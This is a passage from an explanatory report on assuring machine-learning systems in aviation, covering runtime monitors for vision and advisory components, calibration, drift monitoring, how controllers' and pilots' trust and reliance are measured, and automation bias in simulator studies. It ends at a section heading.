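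### Checking conditions against the ODD

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested such monitors at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), using a drone to represent an air taxi that must not land if anyone is on the pad.

The first monitor checked whether conditions were inside the network's ODD. It compared measurements from the drone's sensors with fixed limits and reported any violation. The drone had to be 20 to 50 metres above the ground, fly no faster than 10 metres per second, keep its camera within 10 degrees of vertical and stay inside a virtual fence.

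Engineers can verify these comparisons by conventional means. The comparisons fail if the ODD leaves out a condition that matters, or if the aircraft has no way to measure it. A landing system can calculate the sun's elevation from the time and its position, but it may be unable to detect that the runway is wet.

### Comparing the input with the training data

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data. DLR's monitor calculated the brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (used as a measure of contrast) of each camera image. It then calculated how far the image was from the training images and rejected the image if the distance exceeded a cutoff.

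The team used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how properties vary together. For two properties, it is

D = √[(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

where z₁ and z₂ are the number of standard deviations by which each property differs from its average, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose brighter training images usually have more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both properties has a distance of only 1.6. If it is 1.5 above average in brightness but 1.5 below in edges, the distance is 4.7, although neither value is remarkable by itself. An overexposed image could look like this, because glare washes out detail.

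However, four numbers leave out most of what is in an image. Cutting a photograph into tiles and shuffling them would not change its brightness, saturation or entropy. An image of a person in grey clothes on grey concrete could produce ordinary values even if the network missed the person. The monitor can also make the opposite error and reject an unusual image that the network would have handled correctly.

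The DLR team recorded 6,993 images on twelve flights. On some flights they deliberately broke the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera 45 degrees, and on one they put adhesive tape over the lens to blur the images. They concluded that ODD monitoring can support performance and safety. But they used mannequins on a single airfield in good daylight, so the results may not carry over to a busy city.

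### Checking whether the output is plausible

A monitor can also check the network's answer. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, did this for a network that locates the four corners of a runway. Their monitor takes the corner positions, the network's stated uncertainty about each and the runway's known dimensions. It then accepts or rejects the whole set of corners in three steps:

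1. It calculates the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four corners.
2. It works out where the corners should appear in an image taken from there.
3. It compares these positions with the network's, divides each difference by the stated uncertainty, and adds up the squares. If the total is too high, it rejects the answer.

Satellite-navigation receivers use a similar method to detect faulty signals. The four corners give eight coordinates, and estimating the aircraft's position and attitude uses six, which leaves two for checking consistency. If the stated uncertainties are correct, the total exceeds a threshold t by chance with probability e^(−t/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives about one false alarm per 1,000 images.

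Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor by shifting the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, a kind of error the network makes. The totals for these errors were clearly separate from those for normal outputs.

The check fails when the errors are consistent with one another. If the network mistook a parallel runway of the same length and width for the correct one, the corners would fit and the monitor would accept them. A taxiway usually has different proportions, so the monitor is more likely to reject it, but perhaps not from several kilometres away, where runway and taxiway are both only a few pixels wide. Comparing the calculated position with satellite navigation could catch both mistakes.

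A conventional program could also test the output of the controllers' conflict-resolution adviser. It would project the aircraft's paths after the proposed turn and check whether the aircraft would stay far enough apart. But if the program assumes that pilots will follow their planned routes, it will be least reliable near thunderstorms, just like the adviser.

### When to believe a model's stated confidence

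Many models attach a confidence level to each answer. These levels are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A common measure of calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The table gives invented results for 1,000 of the adviser's proposals, 100 of them near storms.

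| Stated confidence | Proposals | Sound | Share sound | Gap (percentage points) | Sound near storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 585 | 97.5% | 1.5 | 50 of 60 |
| 95% | 300 | 286 | 95.3% | 0.3 | 23 of 30 |
| 90% | 100 | 91 | 91.0% | 1.0 | 7 of 10 |

The calibration error is only (600 × 1.5 + 300 × 0.3 + 100 × 1.0) / 1,000, or about 1.1 percentage points, but near storms the adviser's average stated confidence is 97% while only 80 of its 100 proposals are sound. The overall error is small despite this because storms are rare and the adviser is slightly underconfident in clear weather. Developers should therefore measure calibration separately for each important condition before deciding how to show confidence to controllers.

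Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence levels are useful. If the adviser gave every proposal a confidence of 96%, it would be almost perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 cases, but the controller couldn't tell which proposals to check. Forecasters would say that these confidence levels lack sharpness.

A system's stated confidence is most believable in conditions where the developer has already compared it with actual results. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a design for mission-critical automation, notes that uncertainty estimates become less reliable when the data shift, which is when an independent check is most needed. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network can be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images.

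On familiar images, their network was only slightly overconfident, and increasing its stated uncertainties by about 20% would correct this. But without that correction, a monitor that relies on those uncertainties and is set to give one false alarm in 1,000 images will give about one in 120.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a margin of error from a model's past errors instead of its confidence score. Suppose a developer measures the detector's sideways position error on 999 approaches not used in training, then ranks the errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th is 4 metres, the error on the next approach will be at most 4 metres with a probability of at least 99%. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 990 of them are within the margin. In general, for n recorded errors and an accepted miss rate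 α, the margin is the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The method works with any model, though a poor model will have a wide margin. It assumes exchangeability, meaning the new case and the recorded ones could equally well have arrived in any order. If the records contain no low-sun approaches, the guarantee doesn't apply to a flight into low sun. Even with representative records, the guarantee holds only on average. If one approach in 1,000 has a low sun and the margin is wrong on all of them, it can still be right on 99% of approaches overall. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 10,000 would also require at least 9,999 recorded approaches, so extensive testing is still necessary.

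A similar ranking can detect unfamiliar inputs. A monitor scores how strange each input is and raises an alarm if fewer than, say, 1% of recorded cases were at least as strange. Koutsoukos describes such monitors in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* and lists airport images among the data used to evaluate them. Some of these monitors score inputs with neural networks, which may make them more sensitive but also harder to verify.

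### How much a monitor reduces risk

If the fallback always works, the rate of unsafe outcomes is

P(unsafe) = P(AI fails) × P(monitor misses | AI fails)

The second probability is the share of the AI's failures that the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor missed one in 100 detector failures when engineers tested it in mid-morning light. If this rate held in all conditions, a detector that failed once in 4,000 approaches would cause an unsafe outcome only once in 400,000 approaches. But if the monitor uses the same camera as the detector, glare from a low sun over a wet runway could make it miss half the failures.

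| | Low sun, wet runway | All other approaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector failures, per approach flown | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Share the monitor misses | 50% | 1% | 40% |
| Unsafe outcomes, per approach flown | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 million | About 1 in 10,000 |

The monitor then reduces the risk by a factor of only 2.5 instead of 100. *GURU* describes the same concern in nuclear power, where a software fault can affect every identical copy at once. The established defence is to use different designs. Satellite navigation is a good monitor for a camera because it is immune to glare.

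It is also hard to show that a monitor rarely misses a failure. To cut the rate of unsafe outcomes from one in 4,000 approaches to one in ten million, the monitor must miss no more than one failure in 2,500. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 7,500 independent detector failures, all caught by the monitor. At one failure per 4,000 approaches, that would require 30 million approaches, as many as testing the complete system directly.

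A monitor therefore makes the evidence easier to obtain only if engineers can prove that it works or create failures artificially, as Valentin and colleagues did. Artificial failures are useful only if they resemble real ones. Engineers also need evidence that the fallback works. If the monitor misses 1% of AI failures and the fallback fails in 1% of the cases where it is needed, almost 2% of AI failures remain unsafe.

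### The cost of false interventions

A more sensitive monitor catches more failures but usually interrupts more good approaches. Suppose a monitor wrongly orders a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away, once in 200 approaches. In 4,000 approaches, it would order 20 unnecessary go-arounds, while the detector it checks would fail about once. About 95% of the monitor's alarms would be false, so crews might start to ignore them.

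Unnecessary interventions can also be dangerous. If one in 100,000 go-arounds led to a serious accident, the false alarms would add a risk of one in 20 million per approach. That would be half the risk allowed by a safety target of one in ten million. Stopping on a runway is dangerous if another aircraft is about to land.

ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly between the AI and the fallback. The F-16 ground-collision system limits false interventions by waiting until a pilot would normally have pulled up already. It can wait that long because it needs very little time to recover the aircraft. A landing monitor may have to act earlier, when there is less evidence that anything is wrong.

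### Monitoring after deployment

A model whose parameters never change can still become less reliable when its operating conditions change. In data drift, the inputs change. For example, a replacement camera might show colours differently, or new aircraft types might climb faster than those in the adviser's training data. In concept drift, the correct answer to the same input changes. If an air traffic provider changed the altitude at which aircraft must enter the next sector, a proposal that used to be sound might no longer be sound. An out-of-distribution monitor would not detect this change, because the traffic would look the same.

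*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) defines drift monitoring as continuously checking both inputs and outputs against the baseline from training. Input changes show up quickly, but they don't show whether performance has suffered. To determine that, someone has to judge whether the outputs were correct, which can take time.

Suppose the adviser's rate of unsound proposals in clear weather doubles from 2% to 4%. In a sample of 1,000 proposals, reviewers would then find about 40 unsound ones on average instead of 20. If they investigated whenever they found 32 or more, they would catch the doubling about nine times in ten, and less than 1% of samples would trigger an investigation when the rate was still 2%. One sector producing ten proposals an hour would need about four days of continuous operation to produce that many. One hundred sectors would need only an hour, but combining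 their results could hide a local problem. If the rate doubled in just one sector, the overall rate would rise from 2% to 2.02%.

EASA tells authorities to ask how an organisation will detect and manage data drift, declining performance, misuse, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour in service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for this stage remains vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. A sensible plan would set triggers for reassessment in advance, such as a new sensor, redrawn airspace, a change in procedures, a rise in interventions, or a single serious failure that the monitor missed. An unexpected fall in interventions also deserves investigation, because the monitor may have stopped working.

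Model updates are a harder case. ASTM designed F3269 partly so that developers could improve the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the monitor and fallback keep the system safe. This is reasonable if the monitor directly measures a safety limit, such as distance from the centreline, and the fallback works regardless of what the network does. It is less convincing if the monitor depends on the model's uncertainty estimates or training data. A retrained runway detector might misplace all four corners in a mutually consistent way where the old version misplaced only one, and the geometric check would miss errors it used to catch. The developer would need to recalibrate the new model's confidence and remeasure the monitor's miss rate on the new model's failures.

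## How to measure whether trust matches reliability

Software monitors catch some of an AI system's errors, and the pilot or controller has to catch the rest. Evidence that controllers can do this with the conflict-resolution adviser must show that they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the field, lists 30 measures of trust, from questionnaires to skin sensors. Most record how much people trust or use a system, but not whether they do so at the right moments.

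### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, seven expressing trust and five distrust, and people rate each from 1 to 7. Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve into a single score.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the checklist on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems in operation. A single score fitted the data poorly because trust and distrust behaved as two separate attitudes. Suppose a controller finds the adviser dependable in clear weather and alarming near storms, and gives every statement a 6. Once the distrust statements are reverse-scored, her average is 4.3. A colleague with no opinion, who answers 4 throughout, scores 4.0, so the averages barely distinguish the two controllers.

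Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the original checklist also skews answers towards positive ratings. A high average may therefore be partly due to the checklist itself. The bias matters less when a developer compares two versions of a display, provided it affects both equally.

A more basic difficulty is that a trust rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any success rate, so it can't be too high or too low for an adviser that is right 80% of the time. A trial could instead ask controllers how many of the next 100 proposals near storms will be sound, and compare their answers with the true figure of 80. But *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it.

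### Why stated trust and reliance come apart

In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and their reliance (how often they used a system or agreed with it). The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15. At that average, differences in trust ratings account for only about 2% of the differences in reliance.

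Trust is still relevant. The correlations compare different people, and two people with the same level of trust may give different ratings. Some studies that Patton reviewed also found that trust helps explain why people rely more on more reliable automation. But Patton and Wickens (2024) report in *The relationship of trust and dependence* that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. So after an adviser improves, a questionnaire could suggest that controllers have adjusted to it before their reliance has caught up.

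Pilots show a similar gap between the trust they report and how they use automation. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 US Army aviators four simulated tasks to manage at once, including tracking a target and handling communications. The aviators could hand any task to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable, and they completed the Jian trust checklist after each five-minute trial. Their trust scores did not predict how long they left the automation on, how often they chose to switch it on, or how often they switched it on when prompted. They followed prompts more often when their workload was higher.

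The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. This may have been reasonable, even though it looks like poor calibration. Their task scores rose as they used the automation more, so even the 70% version may have been worth leaving on. Five minutes is also a short time to learn how reliable something is, and with 17 people the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and use.

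Self-confidence explains part of the gap. In Patton's own experiments, which included managing a simulated warehouse and identifying hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. An experienced controller may trust the adviser more than a trainee does but still reject its proposals because she trusts her own solutions more, while the trainee follows it because he has even less trust in himself. Someone who looked only at their trust ratings would wrongly expect the experienced controller to rely on the adviser more.

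### What surveys of aviation professionals show

Surveys of the profession collect trust ratings on a larger scale. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports on a three-week EASA survey that closed in January 2024, with 231 valid responses from aviation professionals. They read eight hypothetical scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. Comfort averaged 4.58, acceptance 4.34 and trust 4.28, averaging 4.4 overall. EASA (2025) announced the 4.4 as an acceptance rating, but it combines all three.

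Respondents were most favourable to AI that assigns airlines to terminals, with an average rating of 4.88. Working in a team with AI scored 4.71, AI that starts a go-around for the pilot 4.46, and AI that monitors a pilot's physiological data 4.18. The lowest ratings went to a scenario in which AI takes over a controller's role and the controller's skills decline, where comfort averaged 3.62. About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario. Support for regulation was much stronger. In slides published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, it ranges from 80.5% for assigning terminals to 98.3% for teaming.

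EASA circulated the survey among its own AI contacts and online, and people chose whether to answer. About 76% of respondents worked directly with AI and 17% worked for national authorities, so they probably don't represent ordinary pilots and controllers. Even with a better sample, the survey would not measure calibration, because its scenarios described imaginary systems, which have no actual reliability to compare with the average trust rating of 4.28.

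The survey is more useful as a list of things to test. For instance, respondents to the scenario about lost skills were convinced they could not recover the situation manually if the technology failed. An air traffic provider can check this belief in a simulator.

### Counting what operators follow and reject

A direct test of calibration checks whether people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Suppose two controllers, A and B, receive the same 100 proposals on a day when storms affect nearly half the traffic. Reviewers later judge 90 of the proposals sound and 10 unsound. The table uses invented penalties of 1 for rejecting a sound proposal, which creates extra work, and 50 for following an unsound one.

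| Proposal | Controller's response | Name | A | B | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Follows it | Appropriate reliance | 88 | 80 | 0 |
| Sound | Rejects it | Under-reliance | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Unsound | Follows it | Over-reliance | 9 | 2 | 50 |
| Unsound | Rejects it | Appropriate rejection | 1 | 8 | 0 |

A's errors are more serious than B's, but neither acceptance rate nor accuracy shows this. A accepts 97% of proposals and B accepts 82%, so a manager who tracked acceptance would think that A was making better use of the adviser. If rejecting a sound proposal counts as an error, A has 89 good outcomes and B has 88. The difference appears when errors are weighted by severity, with 50 points for accepting an unsound proposal and 1 for rejecting a sound one. A's errors then total 9 × 50 + 2 × 1 = 452, and B's total 2 × 50 + 10 × 1 = 110.

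The exact weights given to the two kinds of error hardly affect the ranking. B ranks higher whenever following an unsound proposal is more than about 1.14 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, and in air traffic control it is far more harmful than that. Accuracy is misleading here partly because most conflicts have several sound solutions, so a controller who rejects one can still use another. If both controllers solve every conflict safely when they reject a proposal, 98 of B's conflicts end safely, compared with 91 of A's.

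The size of the penalties affects whether the adviser is worth having. A controller who rejected all 100 proposals would incur only 90 in penalties, less than either A or B. Neither an acceptance rate nor a trust questionnaire would show this.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 experiments, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. The participants in 20 of the experiments were lay people or crowd workers, so the results may not transfer to controllers.

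A controller who issues the turn an AI recommends isn't necessarily relying on it, because they might have chosen the same turn anyway. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the advice. In most experiments in the review, participants therefore make a decision, see the advice, and can then change their minds. Researchers can then calculate how often people switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their decision when they were right and the AI was wrong.

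This method suits the adviser less well, because on the job a controller sees its proposal first. A trial that makes her solve every conflict first gives her something to compare the proposal with, so it would probably overestimate how many of its errors she catches on the job.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Controller A might follow bad proposals because he can't recognise them, or because he accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, distinguishes between these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

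Let H be the share of sound proposals that a controller follows and F the share of unsound ones. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, and response bias, c, are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A controller who follows sound and unsound proposals equally often has a sensitivity of zero, however many she accepts. Bias is negative if she tends to accept proposals and positive if she tends to reject them. Controller A follows 88 of 90 sound proposals and 9 of 10 unsound ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.73 and a bias of −1.65. Controller B has a sensitivity of 2.06 and a bias of −0.19. A is therefore worse than B at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, and much more inclined to accept proposals.

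Bias and sensitivity need different remedies. Telling A to be more sceptical would change his bias but not his sensitivity. If he had B's bias but kept his own sensitivity, he would follow about four of the ten unsound proposals instead of nine, but would reject 26 of the 90 sound ones. To do better than that, he needs better information about each proposal or more skill in judging it.

The right bias depends on the stakes, so two controllers with the same accurate view of the adviser's reliability should behave differently if an error would be more dangerous in one sector than in the other. If p is the chance that a proposal is unsound, the expected loss is 50p from following it and 1 − p from rejecting it. A controller should therefore reject any proposal with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being unsound. By this standard, even B accepts too readily. With the same sensitivity and the best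 bias, she would reject about 38 of the 90 sound proposals, follow an unsound one once in about 320 proposals, and cut her loss from 110 to 54. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general formula for the best threshold and describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

People generally find it hard to tell good advice from bad. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These rates correspond to a sensitivity of only about 0.4, with a bias of 0.6 towards rejecting advice. The bias may be different for controllers, because the participants had already committed to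 an answer before seeing the AI's. The low sensitivity is harder to dismiss, because some participants were doctors working in their own specialty.

### Eye-tracking and physiological measures

A controller's decision doesn't show how she reached it. If she accepts a sound AI proposal after two seconds, she may have recognised a familiar conflict or not looked at all. An eye tracker can record whether she looked at both aircraft's altitudes before accepting, but not whether she registered them.

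People who trust automation more seem to monitor it less. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, but that average comes from only three correlations in two experiments, with 35 and six participants. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three further experiments. People looked at the automation less when they trusted its performance more, but their trust in how it worked or why it was built made no clear difference.

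Checking a system less often is sensible if it has proved reliable, so a trial must compare how often people check the system with how reliable it is to measure calibration. The adviser is less reliable near storms, so a controller who checks its proposals equally there and in clear weather is either wasting effort in clear weather or taking a risk near storms, even if she has not yet followed a bad proposal.

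Physiological measures are a less direct way to tell whether trust matches reliability. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* argues for them because the same decision to accept advice can hide different attitudes, which brain recordings might reveal. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance, a sign of calm, goes with greater trust, but a controller also becomes calmer when traffic thins out. Ranes and colleagues recorded heart activity and eye movements but left them out of their trust analysis, reasoning that the usual physiological measures reflect stress more than trust.

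### Rare errors and injected failures

The most important row in the table of followed and rejected proposals covers unsound proposals, and a good system produces few of them. In clear weather the adviser makes ten proposals an hour, of which one in fifty is unsound, so two-thirds of two-hour simulator sessions would contain no unsound proposals. Researchers therefore add artificial errors, a practice called failure injection.

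Planting errors in an AI's output to measure people's reliance on it also changes that reliance. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people use an AI to produce diagrams and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used the AI less. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people who search for something rare, such as a diseased blood cell, miss more of the cases that do occur. Controllers in a trial full of errors will therefore probably be more alert than they would be at work, where errors are rarer.

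Even a perfectly rational controller would catch a different share of unsound proposals in service than in a trial. Suppose B keeps her sensitivity of 2.06 and always adopts the best bias for the error rate and the consequences of each kind of mistake. In a trial where one proposal in ten is unsound, she would catch 97% of the unsound ones. In clear-weather service, where one in fifty is unsound, she would catch only 85%, because the same degree of suspicion is more likely to be mistaken. She would follow almost five times as large a share of the unsound proposals as in the trial. Sensitivity should carry over from trial to service better than the catch rate does, so trial reports should include both.

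The small number of trials adds to the uncertainty. B followed two of the ten unsound proposals, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. If she had followed none, z(F) would be infinite and her sensitivity impossible to calculate. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors and 1 to the number of unsound proposals, which turns 0 out of 10 into 0.5 out of 11.

The next table shows how many unsound proposals controllers must face, and catch without exception, to demonstrate a minimum catch rate with 95% confidence.

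| Catch rate to demonstrate | Unsound proposals, all caught | Hours if 1 in 50 is unsound | Hours if 1 in 10 is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 70 | 14 |
| 90% | 29 | 145 | 29 |
| 95% | 59 | 295 | 59 |
| 99% | 299 | 1,495 | 299 |

If the controllers miss one error, the figure in the last row rises to about 470 proposals. These figures also assume that every catch is independent, but a careless controller will tend to miss several errors. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each person sees and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With a correlation of 0.1, showing 30 errors to each of ten controllers provides about as much evidence as 77 independent errors, while showing three to each of 100 controllers provides as much as 250.

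The most realistic trial would give each controller a single unsound proposal after days of good ones, before anyone had reason to expect it. Demonstrating a 99% catch rate this way would require 299 controllers, more than many air traffic providers could spare, while demonstrating 90% would require a feasible 29. An applicant who has tested only 29 controllers should use 90% rather than 99% in the safety assessment.

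## How over-trust arises and what harm it does

When a conflict-resolution tool has worked well for months, a controller can start to check its proposals less carefully, even though she is as skilled as before. Psychologists were studying this change in pilots long before machine learning was used in cockpits, and much of the evidence still comes from conventional automation.

### Complacency

Complacency means monitoring a system less closely than it needs because it has been working well. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to step in when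 it missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching malfunctions the routine had missed.

In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people caught the failures efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and the other tasks must have drawn attention away from them. This is a problem because a controller needs the adviser most when she is busy, which is when she has the least attention to spare for checking it.

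Calling an operator complacent suggests that she is at fault. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even an ideal monitor has to divide her attention and will sometimes be looking elsewhere. To prove it, researchers would need to show that the operator checked less often than she should have.

On the previous section's scale, following an unsound proposal carries a penalty of 50 points. If one in 50 of an adviser's proposals is unsound, a thorough check saves one point on average. If a second adviser's proposals are unsound one time in 500, the check saves a tenth of a point. Suppose the check takes a controller 20 seconds, and neglecting her other traffic for that long carries a penalty of half a point. She should then check every proposal from the first adviser and none from the second.

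The 1993 results don't fit this account perfectly. Averaged over time, the alternating routine was about as reliable as the constant ones taken together, so someone who responded only to the average failure rate would have checked equally often in both conditions. But watching something more closely when its behaviour keeps changing is also reasonable, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people were careless or sensible.

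Whether an operator is to blame for over-trusting a system matters less to a regulator than to the operator's reputation. If a safety assessment assumes that controllers check every proposal, and a sensible controller wouldn't, the assessment is wrong. Investigators still tend to divide the blame between operator and machine. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* gives the example of a Sriwijaya Air crash that killed 62 people in January 2021, which the Indonesian authorities blamed partly on the pilots and partly on a faulty autothrottle.

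### Why a better system's failures are harder to catch

The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) described monitoring a highly reliable aircraft as "a classic vigilance task", in which a person waits for something that hardly ever happens. People are bad at this, especially when tired. The comparison of trials with everyday service also showed that even a perfectly rational controller misses a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

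The next table shows how this could affect the adviser at ten proposals an hour. The falling catch rates are invented.

| Unsound proposals | One appears every | Controller catches | She follows one every | If she still caught 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 5 hours | 90% | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| 1 in 500 | 50 hours | 50% | 100 hours | 500 hours |
| 1 in 5,000 | 500 hours | 10% | 556 hours | 5,000 hours |

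The best adviser is still the safest here, even though the controller catches almost none of its errors. But a safety assessment that still assumed the original 90% catch rate would underestimate the risk ninefold. If the controller works 1,000 hours a year, she will see only two unsound proposals in that time, too few to learn to recognize them.

Improving the adviser can increase the risk if the controller was very good at catching its errors. Suppose one proposal in 50 was unsound and she caught 99% of these, so she followed an unsound proposal once every 500 hours. If the adviser becomes ten times as reliable but her catch rate falls below 90%, she will follow unsound proposals more often than before.

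### Automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation didn't flag it.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested for this bias in pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. The best-known test used a false engine-fire warning. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), pilots made simulated flights using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could show an engine fire. When the false warning came, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

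The decision is defensible, since ignoring a real fire could be far worse than losing a healthy engine. Acting without confirmation is harder to defend when five other indicators were available. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may be the cause, because a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that the computer is more likely to be right.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An air traffic provider therefore can't rely only on what controllers say afterwards to find out whether they check proposals.

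The researchers tried to reduce errors by making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Regardless of the intervention, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers made that comparison after the fact, and conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, so it doesn't show that employers can get the same result by telling pilots they are responsible.

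### Pilots with a diversion adviser

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a system that resembles current proposals for AI in the cockpit. They divided 32 professional pilots into four groups of eight, and each pilot flew three simulated emergencies with a tablet that compared possible diversion airports. One group saw only a table of facts, and another also received ranked recommendations. For the third group, the system gave no recommendations but highlighted possible problems throughout the flight. The fourth group had both. The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, but it weighed so many factors that pilots could hardly have worked out why it ranked one airport above another.

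In the last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for the other aircraft bound for Hamburg, which would also divert there and fill it up. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in the table, and they counted choosing Hanover without thinking about traffic as over-reliance.

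| What the pilots saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Facts only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the first two groups was statistically significant, and with eight pilots in each, the estimate is very imprecise, ranging from almost no effect to a nearly 40-fold increase in risk. More time would not necessarily have helped, because the pilots were not in a hurry. This was the least urgent scenario, and those with recommendations took about as long to decide as those without. Two of the three pilots who reasoned independently of the recommendations did consider traffic, which suggests that seeing an answer first narrows what people think about.

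Even the system's highlighting influenced pilots somewhat. It marked slightly wet runways at several airports in red, and pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they judged the runways safe.

In the second scenario, pilots could agree with the system without relying on it. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and the system favoured Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer. All but one of the 32 pilots went there, including seven of the eight who had seen only the facts.

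### Pilots with a language model

In Arnold, Robertson and colleagues' *A Pilot Study* (2025), 23 pilots flew a simulated light aircraft from a hot, high mountain airport, in scenarios based on fatal accidents. Eleven of them could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model. The researchers had supplied it with aircraft manuals and other aviation material. The other 12 had a purpose-built assistant that gave short warnings without being asked.

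In the first scenario, the engine was not producing full power, and the only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. All eleven pilots with the language model took off and crashed. The model answered questions but gave no warnings unless asked, and a pilot who didn't suspect the engine had no reason to ask about it. This resembles an omission error, but the experiment had no group without an assistant, so it can't show that having the model made pilots less watchful.

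Nine of the eleven then stopped using the model. The other two asked it about flaps, the panels that extend from the wing for extra lift. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but this one needed them fully up in those conditions. The model gave the wrong setting, which matched what most pilots already believed. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the advice contributed to two crashes.

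However, the model was not the main reason pilots failed. Seven of the eleven never completed the second flight, and at least five of those had not consulted the model. Newer models are also much more capable, so the study is weak evidence of how often a current one would make this mistake. It is more useful for showing that wrong advice is especially hard to catch when it confirms what the pilot already thinks. A pilot who had doubts about the flaps might have opened the 419-page handbook, but a confident answer removed the reason to check it.

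### Who resists bad advice

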